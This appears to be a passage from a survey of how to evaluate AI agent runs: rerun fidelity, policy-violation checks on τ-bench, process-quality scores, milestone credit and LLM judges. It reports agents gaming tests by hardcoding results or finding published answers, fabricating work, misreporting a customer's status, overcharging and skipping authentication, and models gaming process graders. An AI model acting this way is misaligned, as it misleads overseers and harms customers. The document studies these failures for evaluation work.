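One supervisor, GPT-6.1 Sol, still did much better with hindsight. It gained 45.2 points when it knew that a run had failed, but 30.6 when it supervised the same run live. It often stepped in early and told the agent to read something, so the agent could still make its mistake later.

### When a rerun is a fair test

A rerun is informative only if the restored environment behaves like the original. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a simulated environment in which tools sometimes fail at random. Copies of each state, restored with the same random seed, always matched one another. But they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. This happened because the saved state did not include the current position in the sequence of random numbers. When the researchers saved that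 position too, every copy matched the original.

Comparing the copies with each other or checking the final grades, which were the same in every case, would not have revealed this problem. An evaluator should therefore first rerun the original actions and compare the results with the log. Canale and Soulis do this for every step before the change and require an exact match. When tools or websites naturally vary between runs, an exact match may be impossible, and the evaluator needs many reruns of both versions instead.

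The evaluator also has to restore the files and the agent's memory to the same moment. In the website run, correcting only the agent's belief about its folder at step 10 would leave several pages in the wrong place, so the test would show whether the agent can clean up after the mistake. To find out whether the mistake caused the failure, the evaluator has to return to step 2, before the agent had written any pages.

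Even in a fully controlled environment, this test can fail to identify the step at which a run went wrong. In 5 of the 62 failures in ReplayRCA, none of the 13 models found a single change that led to success. The models may have missed the right step, or the agent may have made several independent mistakes, in which case correcting only one would not have been enough.

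## Checking whether a successful run broke the rules

A run can also break a rule and still pass. Suppose Maria asks an online shop's agent to refund a lamp she returned. The shop's policy requires the agent to verify a customer's identity before refunding anything. The agent looks up the order number, sees that the lamp has arrived and refunds $80. The order is Maria's and the amount is right, so the database ends in the correct state and the run passes. But the agent never verified that the customer was Maria, and it would have done the same for anyone who knew the order number.

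### Writing the rule as a check on the run

The policy fixes the order of two steps and leaves the others open. A reviewer can write it as a condition on the trajectory:

if the agent refunds order *o* at step *j*, then at some earlier step *i* < *j* it successfully verified the customer who owns *o*

| The agent's actions, in order | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Verify Maria, look up her order, refund it | Complies | Verification comes first |
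| Look up the order, check the delivery, verify Maria, refund the order | Complies | The extra steps don't matter |
| Look up the order, refund it | Violates | No verification |
| Refund the order, verify Maria | Violates | Verification comes too late |
| Verify Maria, refund Paul's order | Violates | The agent verified the wrong customer |

A check that looked only at tool names would accept the last run, so the check also has to compare the verified customer with the order's owner.

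Other rules apply only in certain circumstances. Quan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AgenTest*, write each rule in three parts: the conditions ("Given"), the customer's request ("When") and the behavior the rule requires or forbids ("Then"). In one of their examples, an airline allows a cancellation if the customer booked within the last 24 hours, the airline canceled the flight, the ticket is in business class, or the customer's insurance covers the reason. The agent has to refuse only when all four conditions are false:

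not (C₁ or C₂ or C₃ or C₄) = (not C₁) and (not C₂) and (not C₃) and (not C₄)

A customer who booked a business-class ticket last week can still cancel it, so a check that considered only the booking date would wrongly report a violation.

Ordinary code can check most rules of this kind. In Quan and colleagues' tests where the simulated customer behaved normally, 492 of the 579 checks needed only the tool calls and the database. The others, such as whether a customer had agreed to a change, needed a language model to read the conversation.

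### Successes that a violation cancels

Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, score customer service agents on four dimensions: whether they complete the task, how efficiently they work, how well they serve the customer, and whether they follow procedure. From the last two dimensions they take six yes-or-no checks:

- Did the agent's actions comply with the policy?
- Did it describe the policy correctly?
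- Did it do what it said it had done?
- Did it report prices, times and other data correctly?
- Did it respect the customer's stated wishes?
- Did it answer the customer's questions?

Each check scores 1 or 0, and the agent gets credit for a task only if the product of the benchmark's own verdict and all six checks is 1. A single violation therefore cancels a success. Cao and colleagues ran three models four times on each retail and airline task in τ-bench:

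| Model and domain | Reported success | Success after the checks | Share of successes rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, retail | 79% | 58% | 27% |
| GPT-5, airline | 60% | 44% | 27% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking, retail | 61% | 27% | 56% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking, airline | 48% | 30% | 38% |
| Mistral-Large-3, retail | 68% | 16% | 76% |
| Mistral-Large-3, airline | 40% | 9% | 78% |

The checks also changed the ranking on retail tasks, where Mistral-Large-3 did better than Kimi-K2-Thinking before the checks and worse after them. GPT-5's chance of succeeding in all four attempts at a retail task (pass^4) fell from 58% to 24%. All three models date from 2025, so these rates may not apply to current agents.

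Some of the rejected runs would have cost a customer money. In one, Mistral-Large-3 quoted $69 for an upgrade without looking up the fare. The customer agreed, and the agent then charged $209 to the customer's gift card. The final database was correct because the benchmark expected that upgrade.

In another run, a customer falsely claimed to be a Gold member. GPT-5 looked up the account, which showed a regular membership, but described the customer as a "Gold member" in its handoff to a human colleague. The database stayed unchanged, as the benchmark required, but the colleague might have granted compensation because of the false note.

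Other violations were much milder. Kimi-K2-Thinking told one customer that basic economy tickets cannot be changed, without mentioning that a cabin upgrade was possible. This omission disqualifies a successful run, just as the $140 overcharge does. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that their checks ignore severity and suggest weighting violations by risk.

GPT-5 was both the judge and one of the agents under test. The researchers read all 131 successful airline runs that the judge had rejected and confirmed 124 of the rejections. Their review could not find violations the judge had missed, because it covered only rejected runs.

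A few violations came from the simulation. In one GPT-5 run, the simulated customer agreed to a new booking and ended the conversation in the same message, so the agent had no turn left to make the booking. Cao and colleagues attribute the missing booking to the simulator. But when a Mistral-Large-3 run ended the same way, they counted the missing action against the agent. A reviewer should check that the agent had a chance to keep a promise before recording it as broken.

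### Why the number of violations can mislead

In *Willful Disobedience*, Sharma, Barke and Zorn (2026) present AgentPex, a tool that uses a language model to extract rules from an agent's instructions and check its runs against them. They tested it on 424 customer service runs by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, got a perfect benchmark score on 58 runs, but AgentPex found at least one violation in 48 of them (83%).

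Most of the violations it found were trivial. It recorded 723 across all of Claude's runs, and in 449 of them (62%) Claude wrote to the customer and called a tool in the same message, which the instructions forbid but which usually does not affect the result. The paper appears to say that this happened in 128 of Claude's 140 runs. If so, at most 12 runs were free of it, and it must have occurred in at least 46 of the 48 perfect-score runs with a violation. Sharma and colleagues do not report how many of those 48 also contained a more serious violation.

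The comparison between models shows the problem more clearly:

| Measure | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4.1 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text and a tool call in one message | 449 | 29 | 0 |
| Changed an account without required authentication | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| Score for following the required workflow (out of 100) | 59.2 | 63.7 | 80.6 |

Of the three models in this table, o4-mini had the fewest violations and the highest workflow score, but it was the only one that skipped authentication, the fault in Maria's refund. A company that chose its agent by either measure could pick the one most likely to change an account for someone who doesn't own it.

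AgentPex can also count the same mistake twice. The rule about messages and tool calls can appear in both the output rules and the rules for the order of steps, so one message may lose points under each.

Some of AgentPex's findings may not be violations. In one run with a perfect score, Claude canceled two duplicate flights at a customer's request, and AgentPex flagged it for not looking up the bookings again afterwards. That step came from a plan that a language model had predicted for the task. Looking again is sensible, but a reviewer should confirm that the policy requires a step before counting its omission as a violation.

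### How many violations the final state hides

According to *Testing Multi-Turn Agent Trajectories in CI* (2026), from the newsletter Daily AI in Testing Briefing, AgenTest found that about 60% of agents' logic bugs leave a "completely clean final database state", but the AgenTest paper's actual finding is narrower.

Quan and colleagues tested airline, retail and telecom agents running on either DeepSeek-V4-Flash or Qwen-3.8-Flash. They used a language model to derive 551 rules from the agents' instructions, the descriptions of their tools and general knowledge of the business, and could set up tests for 504. Each of these rules got one test with an ordinary simulated customer and two with a customer who made the agent more likely to make a mistake, for example by agreeing to a change before hearing the details. The agents broke 89 of the rules with DeepSeek and 121 with Qwen.

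For each run with a violation, the researchers then checked whether a rule-abiding run could have produced the same final database. If so, the final state alone could not reveal the violation.

| Runs with a violation | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen-3.8-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Left the database unchanged | 42% | 37% |
| Changed it in a way that a compliant run also could | 18% | 22% |
| Total that the final state cannot reveal | 60% | 59% |

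The 60% is therefore a share of runs, and several runs can break the same rule. "Clean" is also the wrong word for the second row. In the paper's main example, Alice asks the airline's agent to add a bag to Bob's reservation. The agent adds it and charges Bob's credit card. The database looks normal only because Bob could have made the same request.

The 60% figure is a share of the violations, not of all runs. With DeepSeek, 7.7% of the 1,512 test runs broke the rule under test, so about 4.6% broke it in a way the final state could not reveal. Most of these came from the tests designed to provoke mistakes. With ordinary customers, the agents broke only six rules in 504 runs.

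These rates are far below those of Cao and colleagues, mainly because the two teams counted different things. Quan and colleagues counted only breaches of the one rule being tested in each run. They also left out the rule against combining text with a tool call, which the agents broke in 69.3% of ordinary tests with DeepSeek and 32.2% with Qwen. Cao and colleagues examined the whole conversation and rejected a success for any misstatement. The share of successful runs that contain a violation depends heavily on which rules the evaluator checks, so a single figure would mean little.

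### Shortcuts to the answer

A success on a benchmark can be worthless even if the agent harms nobody. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) collected 21,730 runs by nine models on nine benchmarks and used language models to search some of the logs for shortcuts. In eight cases on AssistantBench, a benchmark of web research tasks, agents found the published answers. On two scientific benchmarks, some agents wrote plausible results directly into their code to pass the tests. Like the agents that fabricated success in failed coding runs, these agents presented work they had not done, but their invented results could pass.

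Outside a benchmark, someone who wants a fact may be glad that the agent found it already published, whereas an invented scientific result is useless to everyone. Still, success through either shortcut should not count as evidence of ability.

A run can break the rules through no fault of the agent. Kapoor and colleagues found from the logs that one τ-bench scaffold included examples from the benchmark itself. They excluded the scaffold's results, although the agents had only used the material they were given.

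### Which rules should cancel a success

A veto suits rules that protect people from serious harm, such as lost money, exposed private data or unauthorized changes. It should depend on the risk the agent took, not on whether harm followed, since Maria's refund did no damage only because she was who she said she was.

| Violation | Possible harm | Suggested treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Refunding without verifying the customer | A stranger gets the money | Cancel the success |
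| Charging $209 after the customer agreed to $69 | The customer pays without consent | Cancel the success |
| Saying that a connecting flight leaves at 5 p.m. when it leaves at 11 p.m. | The customer plans around a false time | Cancel the success |
| Adding up a bill without the required calculator | The total may be wrong | Check the total and record the breach |
| Combining text with a tool call | Usually none | Report separately |

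The agent's owner has to set these levels. A message sent with a tool call is harmless in most systems, but it would matter in a system that didn't display the text. Kirgis and colleagues argue that companies deploying agents know best which risks matter in their business and that benchmark designers should ask them.

Their own study of τ-bench gives a reason to do so. In 13 airline tasks, the simulated customer pressed the agent for an exception to the policy. GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely as Gemini 2.5 Flash to give in and grant an improper credit, refund or upgrade, although the two had similar overall reliability scores. An airline whose customers often argue would need to know this before choosing between the models.

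Agents can break important rules that nobody wrote down. Quan and colleagues found that 45 of 89 violations with DeepSeek and 44 of 121 with Qwen concerned unstated rules. The airline's instructions required the agent to identify the customer, but not to check that the customer owned the reservation. A run that adds a bag to Bob's reservation for another customer should still not count as a success, because the airline could not accept that result. The better remedy is to change the tool so that it rejects requests from anyone but the owner, which would protect Bob whichever model the airline used. Minor breaches should still be recorded. A run that breaks no rule can also be poor work, so quality should be measured separately.

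### When the policy is ambiguous

Sometimes the reviewer cannot tell whether the agent broke a rule. In the run with the duplicate flights, Claude asked whether the customer wanted to cancel any of them. The customer named two and asked Claude to cancel them, and it did. If a policy requires an explicit "yes" before any cancellation, a strict reviewer might want the agent to list the details and ask again. AgentPex accepts any reply that clearly means "yes".

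A third verdict, "undecided", keeps such cases out of both totals. Quan and colleagues use one when their judge cannot support a verdict with a quotation from the run. The reviewer can then ask the policy's owner which reading is right, correct the wording and regrade the saved runs. Until the owner answers, reporting the result under both readings is more honest. If 12 of 100 successes break the rule under the strict reading and 3 under the lenient one, the violation rate is 12% or 3%, depending on the owner's answer.

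How the agent handled the ambiguity also matters. If it noticed that the policy was unclear and asked the customer or a supervisor, it acted well under either reading of the policy. If it chose the reading that let it finish sooner and told nobody, the reviewer should record that even if the owner later approves the result.

Reviewers can also create a conflict by writing the rule badly. People who checked the 551 rules in AgenTest found 66 wrong. Thirty had no basis in the source, 19 contradicted the agent's instructions or tool descriptions, and 17 left out a condition. One rule forbade duplicate items in an exchange, which the exchange tool explicitly allows. Some of the flawed airline tasks in τ-bench have the same fault, so an agent could fail them by following the policy or pass them by breaking it. Before using a rule to overturn a success, reviewers should compare it with the full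 policy and try it on a few runs known to be compliant.

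## Scoring the quality of a process

A run that breaks no rule can still be careless, wasteful or lucky. Sahoo and colleagues at Microsoft built AgentLens to score these differences by comparing a coding run with other runs that solved the same task.

### Merging passing runs into a reference

The team collected 2,614 OpenHands runs by eight models on 60 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. Forty-seven of the tasks had at least five passing runs, enough to build a reference. Those 47 tasks account for 1,815 runs, of which 1,136 passed.

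AgentLens builds the reference for a run as follows:

1. It labels every step as exploration, implementation, verification or orchestration, by the rules described earlier.
2. It takes several passing runs of the same task, usually five, and leaves out the run it is about to score.
3. It merges steps that do the same thing. Two steps match if their content is identical, if they work on the same function or class, if they read or edit overlapping lines of a file, or if they run similar commands of the same type.
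4. Where the runs part ways, it keeps each route as a separate branch.

On the Django username bug, for example, two agents might search for the validator and open its file. One might then write a script to confirm the bug, while the other edits the patterns immediately. The reference would have a shared beginning and two branches, and a new run could follow either branch.

A common objection to scoring against a model solution, raised in *DynSTEER* (2026), is that matching runs to a single reference path penalizes legitimate exploration. The branches address this, but a reference made of five runs still contains only the routes those five agents took.

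### Four signals and two formulas

AgentLens then matches the new run to the reference and calculates four signals:

- **Alignment** (0 to 100) measures whether the run contains the steps of the best-matching route in roughly the same order, without many extra ones.
- **Coverage** (0 to 100) is the share of all steps in the reference, on any branch, that the run matches in any order.
- **Coherence** (0 to 1) is high when the run moves forward, for instance from exploring to editing to testing. It falls with each return to an earlier phase and each blind retry.
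- **Timing** (0 to 1) compares the mix of work in the first, middle and last third of the run with the mix in the reference.

The combined score is:

score = 0.20 × alignment + 0.15 × coverage + 0.30 × (100 × coherence) + 0.35 × (100 × timing)

Suppose two runs have the same alignment and coverage, but only one of them is orderly:

| | Orderly run | Disorderly run |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment 60 | 12.0 | 12.0 |
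| Coverage 70 | 10.5 | 10.5 |
| Coherence 0.8 or 0.3 | 24.0 | 9.0 |
| Timing 0.9 or 0.5 | 31.5 | 17.5 |
| **Score** | **78** | **49** |

Both agents did much the same things, and the 29-point gap comes entirely from the order in which they did them.

Sahoo and colleagues tried many combinations of weights on 278 runs from a separate pilot study and kept the one that best separated passing from failing runs. The weights are therefore not based on a view of what good work is. Timing got the largest weight, although on the main set of runs it was the weakest of the four signals on its own.

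AgentLens uses a second formula to sort runs into quality tiers. Coverage of the best-matching route and coherence are worth 25 points each. A run earns up to 18 points for including the same kinds of work as the reference, up to 12 for doing that work in a similar order, and up to 10 for alignment. Passing the tests adds 10. This formula leaves out timing, so the scores of 78 and 49 do not determine the two runs' tiers.

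A passing run is "Ideal" at 70 points or more, "Solid" from 47 to just under 70, and "Lucky" below 47. Sahoo and colleagues call the 70-point cutoff a reporting convention. The study has no evidence that work becomes poor at 47. That cutoff comes from the pilot, where a score of 46.4 on the first formula best separated passes from failures. They rounded it up and applied it to the second formula, which measures something different and gives every passing run ten points at the start.

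### The "Lucky" passes

AgentLens rated 229 of the 1,136 passing runs Ideal (20.2%), 785 Solid (69.1%) and 122 Lucky (10.7%). Fixed rules then sorted the Lucky runs into five categories:

| Category | Runs | Average steps | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal and unverified: a quick fix with no check | 19 | 3.2 | 34,000 |
| Brute force: repeated attempts until one works | 42 | 35.6 | 857,000 |
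| Incomplete: a partial fix that the tests accept | 41 | 12.1 | 162,000 |
| Excessive exploration | 5 | 50.4 | 1,377,000 |
| Divergent but valid: a sound fix by another route | 15 | 15.5 | 233,000 |

Some of these runs were wasteful. In one, GPT-4.1 had to make a one-line change to the way Django saves content types. It made the change at step 6, and the tests passed at step 43. It then reread the same folders for another 57 steps, and the whole run used 2.6 million tokens. A pass mark hides this waste, but luck had little to do with the result.

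Other runs in the group were sound. In one of the 15 divergent runs, GPT-5.2-Codex reproduced a bug in the documentation tool Sphinx, fixed it, confirmed the fix and ran a further test. The run scored 37 because it matched only 11.3% of the reference. Excluding the 15 valid alternatives lowers the Lucky rate from 10.7% to 9.4%.

If the 41 patches classed as incomplete fixes are partial, they contain defects that the tests missed, and better tests could reject them without anyone reading the log. But the category is based on a run's low overlap with the reference, and Sahoo and colleagues do not report testing the patches more strictly, so some may be complete fixes that took fewer steps. A low score could still help an evaluator decide which patches to test again. Excluding both groups leaves 66 runs, or 5.8% of the passing runs.

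Even among those 66, the labels can be harsh. The paper's example of brute force is a GPT-5.2-Codex run on the plotting library Matplotlib. The agent spent four steps searching the wrong folder, found the right one, wrote a script to reproduce the bug, made a single edit and tested it, including on edge cases. AgentLens counted 12 of the 18 steps as waste, though a developer reading the log might see a false start followed by careful work.

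Only 57 of the 122 Lucky runs (47%) contained no verification step at all, according to Sahoo and colleagues' own breakdown. The 94.3% they describe as having missing verification also includes runs that presumably lacked some of the checks in the reference.

Two of the paper's cases suggest a fault in the data. In a task on the Python library Requests, GPT-5.3-Codex reportedly wrote a script to reproduce the bug but never edited the source code, and GPT-4.1 reportedly made no edit at all. Both runs count as passes, although a run that leaves the code unchanged should fail the benchmark's tests. Either AgentLens missed an edit in each log or the tests gave unreliable results. This task supplied 16 of the 122 Lucky runs.

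The word "lucky" also implies that the agent might well fail if it tried again. The data include about five runs per model and task on average, so an evaluator could check whether a model with a Lucky pass on a task failed its other attempts more often than one with an Ideal pass. Sahoo and colleagues do not report this comparison.

### Typical work and necessary work

The reference records what passing agents usually do, including steps they did not need. *MileGPO* (2026), a method for training agents, makes the more general point that the states in successful runs do not necessarily mark reliable progress.

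Scoring a run by how much of a reference solution it covers puts short runs at a disadvantage, because each step can match only one step of the reference. Claude Opus 4.6 fixed a bug in the code checker Pylint in eight steps, and the reference solution had 21, so the run could have covered at most 38% of the reference. It covered 14.3%, and most of what it lacked was verification and bookkeeping. It is fair to criticize the run for the missing tests, but not for the missing bookkeeping.

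Poor runs can also end up in the reference used as the standard. In 30 of the 47 tasks, at least one of the passing runs available for the reference was Lucky. When the team rebuilt the references without such runs, the Lucky rate rose from 8.3% to 9.2%. The 8.3% is lower than the published 10.7% because the rebuilt references drew on different passing runs, so the choice of runs alone can change the headline figure by more than two percentage points.

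### How well the score predicts passing

Sahoo and colleagues checked whether the first formula gives higher scores to passing runs than to failing ones. They report an AUROC of 0.766 for AgentLens, which means that a randomly chosen passing run scores higher than a randomly chosen failing run about 77% of the time. Chance would give 0.5, and perfect separation would give 1.

A simpler method, which compares each run with every other passing run separately and keeps the best match, did better, at 0.805. Merging the runs, as AgentLens does, loses some accuracy but shows where a run diverges from all of them. In a task on the astronomy library Astropy, the merged reference splits in two at step 8. If a run edits a third file at that point, the simpler method only gives it a lower similarity score, whereas AgentLens identifies the step and the file.

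The team also reports that none of the four signals on its own separates passes from failures with statistical significance. This cannot be right for 1,815 runs, because the signals had AUROCs between 0.653 and 0.728, which would be highly significant in a sample that large. The test probably used a much smaller sample.

A high AUROC would not show that the score measures quality among runs that all passed. Testing that would require experienced developers to read and rate a sample of passing runs without seeing the scores. The team's human annotators checked the labels of single steps, but the tiers and categories come from the formulas alone.

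### Rankings of models

The tier formula gives a different ranking of the eight models from the pass rate:

| Model | Rank by pass rate | Rank by quality of passing runs | Pass rate | Average quality | Lucky share of passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1 | 2 | 87.9% | 66.2 | 0.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2 | 1 | 86.8% | 67.4 | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3 | 6 | 77.3% | 56.7 | 18.7% |
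| GPT-5.2-Codex | 4 | 7 | 64.6% | 56.1 | 19.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 5 | 8 | 59.9% | 54.7 | 23.2% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 6 | 5 | 45.9% | 58.3 | 15.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7 | 4 | 42.9% | 59.2 | 7.6% |
| GPT-4o | 8 | 3 | 34.9% | 63.4 | 4.1% |

Every model changes rank, although three move by only one place. GPT-4o rises furthest, from last to third. The order stayed the same on the 22 tasks that all eight models had solved at least once, which suggests that GPT-4o didn't rise just because it passed only the easy tasks. It seems to have worked tidily when it succeeded, but it failed almost two-thirds of its attempts, so its tidiness is of little use to someone who needs a bug fixed.

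Claude Opus 4.6 falls from third to sixth, partly because it produced 17 of the 19 minimal and unverified runs, six of them on a single task. A user with a thorough test suite might welcome a correct fix in three steps, but working this way is risky when no tests run after the agent finishes.

### Comparing a run with the shortest route

*DetourBench* (2026) replaces typical work with a computed minimum. Its tasks take place in small simulated environments, such as a set of shipping or software records, where a program can search every possible sequence of actions and find the shortest one that succeeds. For a successful run:

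efficiency = fewest actions possible / actions the agent took

Five models attempted 25 tasks three times each. On eight tasks every attempt succeeded, so the pass rate did not distinguish the models, but their efficiency differed. One software task needed at least 15 actions. Claude Opus 5 took 17.0 on average (an efficiency of 0.88) and GLM-5.2 took 21.7 (0.69). Neither model repeated an action or made an invalid one, but GLM-5.2 read records it did not need, which a count of repeated actions would have missed.

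The same search shows how far a failed run was from success. Three of the models failed a freight task six times in total, and pass/fail scoring gives all six runs a zero. Two runs stopped one action short, three ran out of actions near the goal, and one committed to the wrong plan and could not undo it.

The minimum is a demanding standard, because the search program starts with information about which of several similar records is the right one, while an agent has to open some of them to find out. The size of the differences is also weak evidence about agents in general, because the researchers favored tasks on which the models differed in success or cost.

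The method would be hard to apply to ordinary coding, because nobody can list every possible sequence of edits and the shortest successful run would usually skip the tests. *DetourBench* avoids the second problem by making it impossible for an agent to reach the goal without reading the necessary evidence.

### The case for grading results instead of paths

Many practitioners would rather not score the process at all. Anthropic's guide says it is "often better" to grade what the agent produces, and Google's *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering* gives similar advice for complex tasks.

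Both guides oppose prescribing an agent's whole route, but neither rejects looking at the process. Google recommends instead that a language model judge whether the agent's steps solved the problem safely. In Anthropic's example of a refund task, the graders require a call that verifies the customer's identity and allow at most ten turns. Anthropic's guide also tells evaluators to read transcripts regularly, because they show whether a failed agent made a real mistake or the grader rejected a valid solution.

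Scoring an agent against a fixed path or a fixed result can penalize it for finding a better approach than the designer anticipated. Anthropic describes a flight-booking task in which Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy and got the customer a better solution. The benchmark marked the run as a failure because its designers had defined a good result too narrowly, though the airline might have preferred that the agent not use the loophole.

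The most serious objection to process scores is that an agent trained on them can learn to produce the signs of good work without doing good work. Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, found that models trained on scores from a step-by-step grader of mathematical reasoning received scores above 0.9 while solving fewer than 4% of the problems. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) describes trained models that added many correct but unnecessary steps without getting more answers right.

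Those graders were language models. AgentLens applies fixed rules, which can be easier to satisfy. If a reference contains all four kinds of work, an agent that has done three of them can gain 4.5 points in the tier formula by adding one matching test run, even if it ignores the result. Sahoo and colleagues suggest using their scores as rewards in training, where this weakness would matter most.

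Rewarding results alone does not solve the problem. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) studies models that reach correct answers to science questions by shortcuts, and suggests that training on results alone encourages this. It offers an untested conjecture to explain why: if only the final answer counts, guessing and checking is always better than giving up, and a worked-out answer scores no higher than a correct guess. The paper recommends penalizing faulty methods too.

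The case for scoring results rather than process is also weaker when a bad step can do serious harm. Gritta, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Process Evaluation for Agentic Systems*, point to the growing risks as agents enter medicine, finance, law and infrastructure. An agent that tries a bad idea while repairing code in a disposable copy wastes only time and tokens, but one working in a payment system might send money to the wrong person.

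Evaluators can resolve most of the disagreement by prescribing only the required steps, such as an identity check before a refund. They can then use a score like AgentLens's to choose which runs to read, without treating an unusual route as a fault.

### Credit for milestones

Partial credit gives more information than pass or fail without judging the steps the agent took. Anthropic recommends it for tasks with several parts. For example, a support agent that identifies the problem and verifies the customer but cannot process the refund has done better than one that fails immediately.

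AgentBoard measured progress towards subgoals in 2024, and *Grounded Checklist Partial Credit for Agent Skill Trajectories* (2026) lists several later benchmarks that use the same idea. One of them, Odysseys, reported that graded checkpoints agreed more closely with human judgments than a single verdict on the whole run did.

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench*, divide each of 46 long command-line tasks into subtasks and score each one from 0 to 1. The total is a weighted average:

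R = (w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₖrₖ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ)

Here r is the score for a subtask and w is its weight. Suppose a task has three subtasks of weight 1 and a final goal of weight 2. An agent that completes two subtasks, half completes the third and misses the goal gets (1 + 1 + 0.5 + 0) / 5 = 0.5.

Seventeen models attempted each task once, for a total of 782 runs:

| Score | Runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
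| 0.95 or more (counted as a pass) | 50 | 6.4% |
| From 0.05 to just under 0.95 | 491 | 62.8% |
| Below 0.05 | 241 | 30.8% |

Pass/fail scoring would give the middle group the same zero as the bottom group. The middle group includes 90 near-misses, which scored at least 0.75. Kimi K2.6 passed no tasks but had five of these near-misses, the best scoring 0.94. The models' ranking by average score agreed only partly with their ranking by pass rate (a correlation of 0.74).

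However, "partial progress" covers a wide range. Only 223 of all the runs scored 0.5 or higher, so more than half of the 491 earned less than half of the available credit. Some of that credit is for simple checks of file formats and command-line behavior, although Li and colleagues gave those checks low weights.

Agents can earn substantial partial credit on tasks they don't finish. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) has 108 desktop tasks, such as submitting an expense claim, with about 27 checkpoints each. The best agent, Claude Opus 4.8, earned 54.8% of the credit but completed only 20.6% of the tasks. On the longest tasks, completion fell almost to zero while partial scores stayed high. An expense claim with the right receipts but the wrong amount may earn most of the points, even though the employee would get the wrong sum. The benchmark therefore treats completion as its main result.

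Designers also have to choose milestones that an agent cannot reach by accident. If a task asks for the shortest walking route and the grader checks only the stops along the way, a driving route would also earn credit. *OSWorld 2.0* looked for such loopholes and for correct solutions that the checkpoints would mark down. *Benchmarking the Residual* (2026) recommends defining each stage by a condition the work has to meet, such as passing the integration tests, rather than by a number of turns or tool calls.

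Li and colleagues check milestones in the final state, as does *OSWorld 2.0*. An agent can therefore reach them in any order and by any route, but the grader still cannot detect a skipped identity check or a correct fix that the agent wrote and then destroyed. *Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?* (2026), which tests agents on computer security puzzles, checks them in the log instead. This works because each puzzle has a single solution path, whereas most office and coding tasks have several.

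Three runs on the Django username bug show what each method rewards:

| Run | Tests | Milestones in the final files | Comparison with the shortest route | Similarity to typical passing runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confirms the bug, fixes both validators, tests them | Pass | 2 of 2 | Several extra steps | High |
| Opens the file, fixes both validators, submits | Pass | 2 of 2 | Close to the minimum | Low |
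| Confirms the bug, fixes one validator, tests only that one | Fail | 1 of 2 | One edit short | Fairly high |

The two passing runs differ only in their checks. An evaluator who cares about that difference can add one milestone, scored from the log, that requires the agent to have run a test covering both validators after its last edit and the test to have passed. The agent can still choose its route, and an irrelevant test earns no credit.

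## How far an automated reviewer can be trusted

Language models did much of the reading behind the findings so far, because people cannot read long logs fast enough. In *TRAIL*, Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues (2025) had four software engineering experts mark every error in 148 agent logs. They spent about 30 minutes on a research run and 40 on a coding run, or roughly two and a half minutes per model or tool call. At that pace, one person would need about 80 hours to review a run of 2,000 steps. Even at 15 seconds per step, the review would take more than eight hours and catch little beyond obvious errors.

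Models are far cheaper than human reviewers. *OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that people took 5 to 20 hours to label each long desktop task step by step. GPT-5.6 Sol, at its highest reasoning setting, labeled all 305 tasks for about $250.

### Ways to arrange a review

The simplest design gives a model the task and the whole log and asks for the faults in one pass. This fails when the log does not fit in the model's context window. In *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents*, Madvil, Dym and colleagues (2026) found that 22.6% of TRAIL's coding logs were too long for GPT-5.4.

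In their own system, built at the evaluation vendor Deepchecks, a model scores each model call and tool call separately, for example on whether the reasoning was sound. Further checks search the whole run for abandoned plans, repeated calls and gaps in the answer. In one run, an agent had to find two airflow figures in a YouTube video but made them up. Human annotators marked four faults. The step checks caught a malformed tool call and the invented figures. The whole-run checks caught the invented figures, the poor searching and the repeated failed calls, but missed the malformed call.

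An evaluator can also split the review by rule. AgentPex, the rule-checking tool from Sharma and colleagues, makes about nine model calls for each customer service run, one for each type of check. Reviewing a run this way costs about two cents and takes a little over two minutes.

The reviewer can also be an agent, as Zhuge and colleagues proposed in 2024 with Agent-as-a-Judge. *EvoGroup* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) first gives its reviewer only an outline of the run. The reviewer picks a suspicious-looking stage, opens that segment, and requests more tool results or messages only when it needs them. The team then uses the diagnoses to revise the tools and memory of a group-chat agent. When the reviewer read complete logs instead, the revised agent's pass rate ended at 69.44%, below its starting rate. This supports selective reading only indirectly, because the experiment measured the agent's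 later success and not whether the diagnoses were right.

### Judging whether the agent succeeded

*AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) collected 1,302 runs by web agents. Experts recorded whether each run had succeeded, caused side effects or got stuck repeating the same actions. Where two experts labeled the same runs, they agreed about success 89.3% of the time.

None of the 12 model judges reached 70% precision. GPT-4o, the best of them, identified 83.1% of the real successes, but about three in ten of the runs it labeled successful had failed. The benchmarks' own rules had higher precision (83.8%) but identified only 55.9% of successes, partly because some required exact wording. One rule rejected a full sentence naming Acadia National Park because it accepted only the park's name.

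More recent figures are higher, though the tasks differ. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on 931 runs by phone agents. Gemini 3 Flash judged 90.9% of them correctly, using a simple prompt and 48 small screenshots from each run. More elaborate methods did not consistently do better.

Pairs of human annotators agreed on 88.4% of these runs before discussing their disagreements. If their mistakes were independent, each person was right about 94% of the time, so the best automated judge was slightly less reliable than one person.

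OSWorld-Pro asks harder questions about each step. The scores below average the F1 for "yes" and "no" answers, and the human column compares two people who labeled the steps independently:

| Question | GPT-5.6 Sol | Human |
|---|---|---|
| Which subgoal does the step serve? | 97.0 | 98.4 |
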